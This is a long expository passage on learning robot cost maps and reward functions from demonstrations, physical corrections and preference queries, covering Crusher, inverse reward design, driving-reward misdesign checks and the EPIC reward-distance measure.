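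Silver and colleagues remove such moments automatically. The program first learns a cost function from one drive alone, and this function may be more complex than the final one. For each time step, it then measures how far the operator's path still is from having the lowest cost (the slack from maximum margin planning), and it removes steps where the slack is unusually large compared with the rest of the drive. The extra complexity is meant to avoid blaming the driver for the limits of the cost function. If even a very flexible function can't fit a step along with the others, those limits are probably not the cause.

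The fault may lie in the vehicle's perception. Suppose the operator steers around deep mud, and none of Crusher's features distinguishes mud from firm soil. No cost function based on those features can account for the swerve, so the program removes it. Silver and colleagues suggest that an engineer should examine the removed steps, since they may point to a capability the vehicle lacks. Here the camera images would show the mud, and the engineer could add a feature for it. Silver and colleagues give no example of this from Crusher.

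They also argue that removing inconsistent steps does little harm, because such steps are unlikely to demonstrate anything important. The mud is a counterexample, because an engineer would most want to know about a hazard that the sensors can't distinguish from safe ground. A program that deleted the evidence without showing it to anyone would make the remaining data look cleaner than they are.

When the researchers removed about 10% of the steps from one drive, the learned costs fitted the remaining 90% better, as expected. They also did better on separate drives, which is encouraging, but the improvement was small and came from a single recording.

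Silver and colleagues decided against having an expert review the demonstrations and delete the bad ones, because this takes time and because someone who didn't notice a small error while driving may not notice it afterwards either. Deleting every imperfect drive would also leave very little to learn from.

### Testing the costs on new paths

To test whether the learned costs work beyond the training data, the team compared the planner's paths with *held-out* demonstrations, which are expert paths that LEARCH had not used. Each point on the planner's path gets a loss of 0 if it lies on the expert's path and close to 1 if it is far away. The *validation loss* is the average over all points.

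One comparison used satellite images of a site of about 60 square kilometres, for which engineers had already built a cost map by hand. A member of the Crusher team who had not worked directly on these maps provided the test paths. The validation loss was 0.675 for the hand-built map and 0.551 for the learned one. (Silver and colleagues call this a 23% reduction, but it is 18%. The hand-built map's loss is 23% higher than the learned map's.)

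They timed the work at a smaller site of 2 square kilometres:

| Method | Expert's time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain classes with hand-tuned costs | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Terrain classes with learned costs | not given separately | 0.52 |
| All features with learned costs | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

The expert spent 40 of the 60 minutes training the terrain classifier and 20 tuning the costs. Learning the costs of the same five classes instead of setting them by hand (the middle row) lowered the loss by only 0.04. Using the original features instead of the classes lowered it by a further 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that the classifier had discarded, which an engineer would have had trouble using by hand.

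Held-out paths are a good check on whether the costs generalize, and the team also used them to choose settings such as the corridor width. But they measure agreement with the expert, which can differ from safety. Because the loss is an average, a path that follows the expert for 990 metres and then crosses a ditch he avoided might score very well. The expert drew the paths from the overhead images, so neither the training paths nor the test paths will account for a hazard that is invisible from above.

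The team's other measure divides the cost of the expert's path by the cost of the planner's path, so a value near 1 means the expert's path has nearly the lowest cost on the map. A map that assigned the same cost to everything would do quite well on this measure, since experts' paths are usually not much longer than the shortest ones.

### Two courses, driven with each map

The team then tested the satellite maps on the vehicle. At each of two sites, Crusher drove the same course once with a learned map and once with a hand-built one. The tests took place several months apart. At the second site, it also drove the course without any map prepared in advance. The researchers scored each drive by adding up the costs that Crusher's onboard perception system assigned to the ground it crossed:

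| Site and map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-built | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-built | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2% to 3% farther but incurred 23% less cost at the first site and 15% less at the second. It also avoided the worst spots. At the second site, the hand-built map led Crusher over ground with a higher cost than any it crossed without a map, although this is only one point on one drive.

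The scores depend on an onboard cost function that engineers had also written by hand. It was a reasonable standard for comparing the maps because it had been tested for years and used much more detailed data than the satellite maps. Any assumptions it shared with the hand-built satellite map would probably have favoured that map, which makes the learned map's lower cost more convincing. But a hazard that the onboard system failed to recognize would not have counted against either map.

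Silver and colleagues report that the difference in cost is statistically significant at the 5% level and the difference in speed at the 10% level. Their calculation treats each stretch between waypoints as an independent trial, but stretches from the same drive share weather, light and map, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Learned maps became the team's standard choice in 2007 and 2008. Crusher used them for more than 600 kilometres of autonomous driving monitored by the sponsor, and for hundreds of kilometres of other field tests. The maps were therefore good enough for regular use on a complex vehicle, though this record doesn't show how many problems a hand-built map would have caused on the same routes.

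### The same demonstrations, a different planner

The onboard cost function had taken far more work than the satellite maps. Over more than three years, engineers had recorded 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters, and tried many others that they didn't keep. Silver and colleagues estimate that this took hundreds of hours. Three operators collected the demonstrations for a learned replacement in a few hours, spread over several months.

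The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of learning, because it leaves out the work of developing LEARCH and because the learned function used perception features that the team had improved during the same years. However, learning continues to save effort after the first version. When engineers change a feature, they can run the new perception software on the recorded sensor data and learn the costs again without anyone driving.

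Crusher has two planners, and it mattered which one was used in training. The global planner finds a route to the goal but ignores the limits on how the vehicle can turn. The local planner compares a small set of short movements that Crusher can make and chooses the one with the lowest total cost, which includes the cost of the global route from the end of the movement to the goal.

The team learned one cost function with each planner. They also tried a third version, because the local planner considers so few movements that it often can't reproduce what the operator did. In this version, the program first replaced the operator's path at each step with the available movement that best matched it, judged mainly by the average cost of the ground it crossed. Crusher drove 295 stretches between waypoints with each of the four functions, more than 150 kilometres in all:

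| Cost function | Average commanded speed | Changes of direction per metre | Motor current | Safety stops per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 3.24 m/s | 0.107 | 7.53 A | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 m/s | 0.081 | 7.11 A | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 0.100 | 7.35 A | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner and adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 m/s | 0.082 | 7.02 A | 0.030 |

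With the cost function learned using the global planner, Crusher drove faster, reversed less and used less current than with the hand-built function, but the operators had to stop it for safety twice as often. The learned obstacle costs were too low for the planner that steered the vehicle.

For example, suppose each square of grass has a cost of 1 and a square with a rock has a cost of 4, so driving over the rock adds 3 to the cost of a path. The global planner can go around the rock by crossing two extra squares of grass, which adds only 2. It therefore avoids the rock, as the operator did, and LEARCH doesn't raise the rock's cost any further. But if the tightest turn Crusher can make adds six squares, going around has a higher cost than driving over the rock, so the local planner drives over it. An engineer looking at the cost map would see that the rock's cost is four times that of the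 surrounding grass and might find nothing wrong.

The version with adjusted demonstrations performed best overall. Silver and colleagues conclude that it was about as safe as the hand-built function while driving faster and causing less wear. The evidence for better driving is fairly strong, but the evidence for equal safety is weaker because the rates in the table correspond to only about 8, 16, 10 and 9 stops. Trials with so few stops could reveal a doubling of the rate but might easily miss an increase of a third.

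The researchers could not use total cost to compare the four functions, as they had with the satellite maps, because each function would have scored the driving by its own measure of cost. They used physical measurements instead, such as speed, tilt and motor current. They chose not to combine these into a single score because that would have meant setting the weights by hand, which was the problem they had set out to avoid.

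These functions assign costs to terrain but not to movements such as sharp turns. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, extended the approach to preferences about movement. In simulation and on a real vehicle, learning again led to better driving than hand tuning and took less of the expert's time.

### Recent cost maps

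Some engineers still learn cost maps by comparing where an expert and a planner drive. Others learn them from the vehicle's own contact with the ground, according to the review of earlier work in *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026). In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) kept the planner in training but used a differentiable version, so the program could calculate directly how a small change in the costs affects the path.

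Training through a planner restricts which planners engineers can use. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, therefore trained a neural network without a planner, using satellite images, aerial laser measurements and 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks that drivers had uploaded to a public map service. The network treats ground without tracks as unknown rather than bad.

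The researchers compared ratings for popular routes and little-used alternatives between the same points, on a scale from 0 (impassable) to 1 (easy to cross). A network trained only on tracks rated the popular routes just 0.019 higher, so its map was nearly uniform away from the tracks. The difference rose to 0.200 when they added mapped roads and their own rules about slopes, sudden changes in height and how strongly the surface reflects laser light. As with the simulated car, engineers had to supply information missing from the demonstrations.

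Viswanath and colleagues also tested how closely their map's paths matched those of human drivers. They say that this measures agreement with drivers, not whether the route is the best one. Drivers follow habits and prefer routes they know. To avoid penalizing a map for finding an equally good alternative, they let the planner propose four routes and scored the one closest to the human's. The learned map's paths were 10% closer to the human paths than those from a hand-designed map that they had tuned separately for each site.

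They then drove a robot over seven routes at two new sites, and also tested it on four of those routes without the long-range map. On those four, its operator had to intervene twice with the map and 14 times without it. The robot still drove somewhat farther than a human operator did. The researchers could trace the extra distance to its causes because they had both the planned path and the driven path. Most of it came from the robot drifting away from a good plan as it steered around nearby obstacles. A smaller part came from the cost map, which sent the robot around thin woodland that a human would have driven straight through.

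## Correcting a learned objective while the robot works

An operator who takes over from a robot prevents one mistake, but the robot will repeat it unless someone changes its objective. The Stanford engineers did this by hand between helicopter flights. Other researchers have written programs that adjust the objective's weights automatically, using input that a person near the robot can easily give, such as another demonstration, a push on the arm or a choice between two movements.

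### Requesting a demonstration

An expert who picks demonstrations in advance has to guess what the robot hasn't learned yet. In *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) instead let the learning system choose where to request a path from the expert. One of their two approaches looks for situations that are novel to the system, and the other looks for situations in which it is uncertain.

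Suppose an off-road vehicle has learned only from recorded drives over grass and gravel. A boulder field is novel because its features are unlike any in the recordings. The best route can also be uncertain on familiar terrain. If the recordings are consistent with a penalty per metre on grass anywhere from 1.5 to 4 times that on gravel, they don't determine whether the planner should cross a meadow or take a gravel track three times as long. A demonstration there would show whether the ratio is above or below 3, while another drive down an ordinary gravel road wouldn't narrow the range.

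Silver and colleagues report that the system performed better on new ground and required less work from the expert. But neither approach would help with mud that the sensors can't distinguish from firm soil. The mud's features would look familiar and its learned cost would look settled, so the program wouldn't request a demonstration.

Other systems check each state as the robot moves and hand control to an expert when uncertainty or novelty passes a threshold. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) criticizes this as time-consuming.

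### Pushing a robot arm

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Many arms use impedance control, which makes them behave like a spring. They yield to a push and return to the planned path when the person lets go. If such an arm carries a mug too high above a table, the person has to hold it down for the rest of the movement. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about the correct weights instead. Their program works as follows:

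1. Plan the path with the highest reward under the current weights.
2. When the person pushes, bend the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants.
3. Compare the feature totals of the two paths and change the weights.
4. Plan again with the new weights and continue the task.

The program repeats this at every time step while the person is pushing. In step 2, it spreads the effect of the push smoothly along the path, so it treats a short downward push as a request to carry the mug lower for a while rather than to dip it suddenly.

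The weights change according to

new w = w + α [Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)],

where Φ lists a path's feature totals and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the mug's height adds up to 6 along the planned path and 4 along the bent one. With α = 0.1, the reward weight on height falls by 0.2, and the next plan keeps the mug lower.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from a model in which people tend to choose pushes that raise the reward without too much effort. After one push, the program looks for the weights w that maximize

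w·[Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)] − ‖w − w₀‖² / (2α),

where w₀ is the starting estimate. The first part favours weights that rank the person's path above the robot's, and the second keeps the weights close to where they started. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. It moves the weights in the same direction as the maximum entropy method, but it doesn't need a complete demonstration and takes effect before the task is over.

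Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm carrying a cup. In different tasks, the arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with the learning program and twice with impedance control alone. Learning significantly reduced the force they applied, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the arm's path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of the task 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without it.

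However, the learning arm was no easier to predict. Participants rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.7, and 4.9 for the arm that didn't learn. One said that after a hard push the learning arm sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". A person can see that the movement has improved without knowing which weights have changed.

The test was also easy in some respects, because the researchers chose the correct objective themselves and showed participants the desired movement. In each task, the program considered only speed and the one feature that needed correcting, so it had few ways to misinterpret a push.

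With more features, a downward push might also bring the cup closer to the laptop, and the program would change both weights. In 2018, the same group found that correcting one feature at a time is easier for people. This suggests that the program should change only the weight of the feature that the push affected most. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) also modified the learning to reduce such unintended changes.

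### Choosing between two movements

A person can't correct a car by pushing it, and may find an aggressive manoeuvre too difficult to demonstrate. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two trajectories instead. Their program keeps a probability distribution over many sets of reward weights and lowers the probability of those that disagree with the person's answers.

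The program generates both trajectories itself, subject to the car's dynamics, and chooses the pair for which an answer should rule out the largest volume of possible weights. The answer rules out nothing if every remaining set of weights gives the same trajectory the higher score, and can rule out half of the sets if they split evenly. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so narrowing 1,000 equally likely candidates to one takes about ten questions even in the ideal case.

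In a driving simulation, this method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories for them. Sadigh and colleagues then tested it with real people.

A question can divide the candidates evenly and still be useless if the person can't tell the trajectories apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes balancing how much a correct answer would reveal against how confidently a person could give it. Suppose two candidate sets of weights are equally likely. One puts trajectory A ahead by 0.1, and the other puts B ahead by 0.1. Under the sigmoid formula, the person picks the better trajectory only 52.5% of the time, so the answer provides about 0.002 bits. If the difference is 3 instead, the person picks the better one 95% of the time and the answer provides about 0.7 bits, which is hundreds of times more, even though both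 questions divide the candidates in half.

Choosing each question only after the previous answer takes computing time and prevents people from answering in parallel. Biyik and Anari (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore select questions in batches. Their results suggest that this method still needs only a few questions and can generate them quickly.

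### Correcting something the robot doesn't measure

All of these methods adjust weights on existing features. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, the program still fits the correction using the features it has, and changes the wrong weights.

Consider an invented example in which an arm carries a cup over a table with a laptop on it. The planner uses a cost function whose only feature for the cup is its height above the table, added up over ten points along the path. The height has a weight of 1. The person pushes the arm sideways around the laptop, and the cup rises a little as the arm swings out:

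| Path | Total height | Points above the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 3.0 | 4 |
| After the push | 3.5 | 0 |

Because these are costs, the update rule subtracts the difference instead of adding it. With α = 1, the height weight falls from 1 to 1 − (3.5 − 3.0) = 0.5. The program now estimates that the person minds height less than it had assumed. This change doesn't make the planner avoid the laptop, since the original path has the lower cost for any positive weight on height. A second push with the same effect lowers the weight to 0. A third makes it negative, and the planner begins to favour carrying the cup high above the laptop.

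In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a real robot arm whose program could change only the weight on distance from the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, the program changed that weight, even though the push was meant to correct the cup's angle, and the arm's path oscillated.

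### Estimating whether the features can explain a correction

Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the program still compares only explanations that use the existing features. Bobu and colleagues therefore also estimate how well the best of these explanations fits. They use the maximum entropy model with an extra number, β:

P(path) ∝ exp(−β × cost of path).

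The person chooses paths at random if β is 0, and almost always chooses the lowest-cost path if β is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights. They take a low estimate as a sign that the features can't explain what the person did. They keep the length of the weight vector at 1 because doubling all the weights would have the same effect as doubling β.

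In one example, the three features are the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the program found the correct weights with the highest available β. A human demonstration of the same behaviour was less precise, and the program found the correct weights with a lower β. In another simulated demonstration, the arm kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the features measured. The program then spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

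This calculation is too slow for pushes, which need an immediate response. For these, the researchers compare the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)],

where k is the number of control dimensions and λ is the penalty on effort. In the laptop example, suppose the person pushes sideways with a strength of 10, while an upward push of 2 would have raised the cup just as much. With k = 7 and λ = 1, β is 7 / [2 × (100 − 4)] ≈ 0.04. Had the person wanted to raise the cup and pushed upward with a strength of 2.1, β would be about 8.5. The low value shows that changing the height was probably not the point of the sideways push.

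To decide what counts as low, the researchers told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes the features could explain. The program uses these recordings to estimate the probability p that the features explain a new push, then multiplies the change in the weights by p. If p is 0.1 in the laptop example, the height weight falls from 1 to 0.95 instead of to 0.5. In the test with the upright cup, this scaling greatly reduced the mistaken change in the table weight.

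The arm still hasn't learned to keep the cup upright, so the person has to go on pushing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could also stop and ask for clarification. An engineer can treat a low β as a sign that something is missing, as with the filter that removed inexplicable moments from Crusher's recordings.

Low confidence can also be a false alarm, because a clumsy push looks much like one that the features can't explain. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the missing feature usually changes along with an existing one, the program may fit the correction well and report high confidence in the wrong weights. Bobu and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as the set of possible objectives grows, since a flexible reward can explain almost any single correction. Only more varied corrections can then show that no single reward explains them all.

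### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when the robot's confidence β falls below a threshold, it asks the person for *feature traces*, which it uses to add a missing feature. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person starts with the cup directly above it and moves the arm outward until the distance is comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

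The program trains a small neural network to assign each arm position a value between 0 and 1. Each position in a trace should have a higher value than later ones, so the network can learn from pairs of positions using the sigmoid formula. The program also trains it to give similar values to the starts of all traces, and to the ends of all traces. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide more than 7,000 comparisons. The comparisons are far from independent, but they contain information that a demonstration doesn't, because they include positions a good path would avoid.

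The new feature starts with a weight of 0. The program then returns to the push it couldn't explain and updates the weight of the feature that changed most, which is normally the new one. In the example, suppose the laptop feature is 1 at each point above the laptop and 0 elsewhere. The push lowers its total from 4 to 0, so its cost weight rises to 4. The height weight stays at 1:

Robot's original plan: 1 × 3.0 + 4 × 4 = 19

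Path after the push: 1 × 3.5 + 4 × 0 = 3.5.

The planner now goes around the laptop and still has a reason to keep the cup low.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy. They tested three tasks, each with one unknown feature, and also gave the network the known features. The demonstrations averaged 61 positions, longer than the traces. Their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested and produced better paths between 100 randomly chosen pairs of start and end points. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, as the method assumes, and the person giving the traces knew exactly which feature was missing.

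In another study, 12 people, again with technical backgrounds, each gave ten traces for each of three features in a simulator. The features they taught were much closer in quality to expert-taught features than to random ones. Rewards that used these features were still more accurate than those from the demonstration method, even though that method had expert data from the physical arm. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, and someone who intervenes because a movement feels uncomfortable may not know which feature is missing or how to demonstrate it.

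Training the network on positions and orientations together produced misleading correlations, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature. Even then, the network learned only the rough shape of a feature that penalized passing between two objects.

A feature learned this way has parameters as unreadable as those of a whole reward network, but it is easier to check because the person who taught it knows what it should measure. An engineer can plot its value for thousands of arm positions. If the laptop feature is high in an empty corner of the table, the engineer can see the mistake before the planner uses the feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the idea to training before the robot starts work, with people teaching the features one at a time and then demonstrating how to combine them.

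Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, instead learned an extra feature from pairwise comparisons of simulated driving. This feature improved predictions of people's choices and differed from person to person. Nobody had to name the missing feature beforehand, so the researchers had to work out afterwards what it measured.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

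A person can push a robot away from a mistake only after noticing it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to avoid some mistakes in settings the reward's designer never considered. They treated the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, valid mainly in the environments the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The reward works well on the training maps. The robot later comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, and drives through it.

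The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training maps:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ),

where φ lists the average feature totals that the written reward produces on those maps, and β now measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava total in φ is 0 and its weight drops out. Lava weights of −100, 0 and 100 therefore explain the written reward equally well. By contrast, the robot did have to choose between dirt and grass, so the written reward is informative about those weights.

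An ordinary planner maximizes the average reward, so it would ignore this information. If the three lava weights are equally likely, their average is 0, and the planner still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and plan for the worst of them at each step. For lava, the worst weight is −100, so the robot goes around it.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the ground in the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered it less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped against a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed on the training maps, but lava later looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. With inverse reward design, the robot planned cautiously and headed for a target that both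 sensors recognized.

A harder version had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Inverse reward design still worked well when the written reward used these measurements directly. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward depended on these labels. The robots that followed the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design had difficulty because the labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements. The program had to find a weighted sum that would explain behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

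A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things even when they would be good. The method also can't recover a true reward outside the set it considers. The experiments used rewards that the researchers picked at random or fixed in advance, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of errors the model assumes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the program combines them as evidence about one true reward. A designer can work on making the robot behave well in one environment at a time, without having to find a single set of weights that works in all of them. The method reduced the burden on designers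 and led to better performance.

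## Testing a reward by the behaviour it prefers

Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about mistakes in a written reward, but it doesn't identify them. An engineer can find some of these mistakes before running the robot by describing a few possible outcomes, adding up the reward for each, and checking that better outcomes get higher totals. This only requires computing the reward, so the engineer doesn't need to read its parameters.

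### Eight checks on published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to research on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. They reviewed all 13 publications they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus six from respected venues that focus more on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of these 19 for closer study and asked their authors for missing details. The rewards they studied were hand-written, but Knox and colleagues suggest using the checks to partly evaluate learned rewards too.

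| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than its outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a safety guarantee |
| Wrong preference order | A clearly worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong risk tolerance | A higher chance of crashing than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
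| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the reward | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Important outcomes that don't affect the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | An outcome that counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained car drove well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

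A reward that fails any of the top four checks has a fault, while the other four only give warnings.

Reward shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based. One publication penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded racing cars for staying near the centre of the track, and acknowledged that the cars therefore didn't take the best line (the mild loophole in the table).

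A reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the learning algorithm and test conditions the designers used. Knox and colleagues still accept changes to the reward when the observed behaviour helps designers better understand what they want. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects better understanding or only suits the test setup, as when the Stanford team raised a penalty to stop their helicopter from oscillating.

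### How much risk a reward accepts

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and the crashing car scored higher than the parked one under seven. For example, the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 point per metre of progress and, by their account, subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, staying parked earns 0 points, crashing halfway earns about 501, and completing the trip earns 1,003.

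This reward still discourages crashes, because a crash ends the trip and loses the remaining points. So an engineer who watched a car trained on it might see nothing wrong. The fault would matter if the car were too unsafe to drive, because driving would still earn more than staying parked.

Even a reward with the right order may accept too much risk. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. If q is the probability of a crash, the expected score for driving is

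(1 − q) × 10 + q × (−100) = 10 − 110q.

This is above 0 as long as q is below 10/110, or about 9%. In general, driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when

q = (success − parked) / (success − crash).

With these scores, a planner would set out on any trip with a crash risk below 9%. To limit the risk to one crash in 100,000 trips, the engineer would have to lower the crash score to about −1,000,000.

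To compare the rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted this probability into a distance per crash. At the 9% limit, the car completes ten trips for every crash. The crash happens halfway through another trip, so the car drives 10.5 trip lengths per crash. Of the two rewards with the right order, one accepted a crash every 0.11 km and the other every 1.02 km. The stricter one would still approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (Their appendix gives a crash score of −515.71 for this reward, which leaves out the speed penalty. The correct score is about −2,342, and the figure of 1.02 km agrees with it.)

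The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stricter reward, because its car moved through crowds at about walking pace. Many of its collisions would presumably be milder than those that drivers report to the police. But a factor of 2,000 is too large for this difference to make the reward look safe.

Changing the time limit can also change the accepted risk, even if the crash penalty stays the same. The 0.11 km reward, which was for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1, a successful crossing 0.8 and a crash −10.1, so crossing scores better on average than waiting if the crash risk is below 17%. The same paper used a 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view. Waiting then scores −3, and if the other scores stay the same, the accepted risk rises to 35%.

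One argument for mild crash penalties is that severe ones may teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value during training.

### How many comparisons are enough

These checks cover only the outcomes that someone thinks to compare. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a small set of questions, like a driver's test, that would establish whether a machine's values agree with a person's.

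Suppose an engineer knows that a reward has the form

R = a × (steps in the right lane) − c × (steps in collision)

but can't see a and c. He wants the right lane to have some value and a step of collision to outweigh 1,000 steps in that lane. Two comparisons are enough. If one step in the right lane scores higher than none, a is positive. If a drive with neither right-lane steps nor collisions scores higher than one with 1,000 right-lane steps and one step of collision, c is greater than 1,000a. Both requirements then hold on every road, because the weights are the same everywhere.

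Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. In the example, the guarantee depends on knowing the form of the reward. The reward would pass both comparisons even if it had no feature for cyclists. When the reward is a neural network of unknown form, correct answers to a few questions don't guarantee correct answers to the rest.

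### Comparing two rewards directly

When researchers know the true reward, they usually judge a learned one by how much true reward a policy trained on it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that the policy may do badly because training failed, even if the learned reward is good. A policy may also do well when the learned reward is bad. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

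Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the rewards themselves, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential-based shaping. Leaving out actions for simplicity, the corrected reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the average reward for going from s to a randomly chosen state, and M is the average of m over all states. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards and converts it into a distance:

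distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. The earlier example with two lanes, where γ was 0.9, shows what the correction does:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle lane | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Move from middle to right | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Stay in the right lane | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
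| Move from right to middle | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |

Before the correction, the correlation is −0.71, as if the two rewards encouraged nearly opposite behaviour. After it, the two rewards are identical and the distance is 0. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the distance either, so EPIC ignores the main differences that an expert's behaviour can't reveal.

However, EPIC does detect differences that matter only when conditions change. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. Both have the same best route when every move succeeds, but one makes a safer route worthwhile when the ground is slippery. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though policies trained without slipping would behave identically.

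In their main experiment, a simulated point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards in one maze, trained new policies on them in a maze with the wall in a different place, and measured the true reward these policies earned. They calculated EPIC from recorded movements, either random ones or a mixture of random and expert ones:

| Reward | EPIC distance, random movements | EPIC distance, mixture | True reward earned in the new maze |
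|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −6.6 |
| Learned from correct reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the good learned rewards from the bad, but it doesn't rank the good ones correctly. The two inverse reinforcement learning methods trained a policy alongside the reward, and these policies did well in the original maze. The rewards failed only when the researchers used them to train new policies from scratch. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward learned with it can be reused.

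The researchers designed Mirage to fool the measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot, so when they are used for the comparison, Mirage seems closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. The mixture reaches the spot often enough to reveal the difference. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy, only covers the situations that occur during testing.

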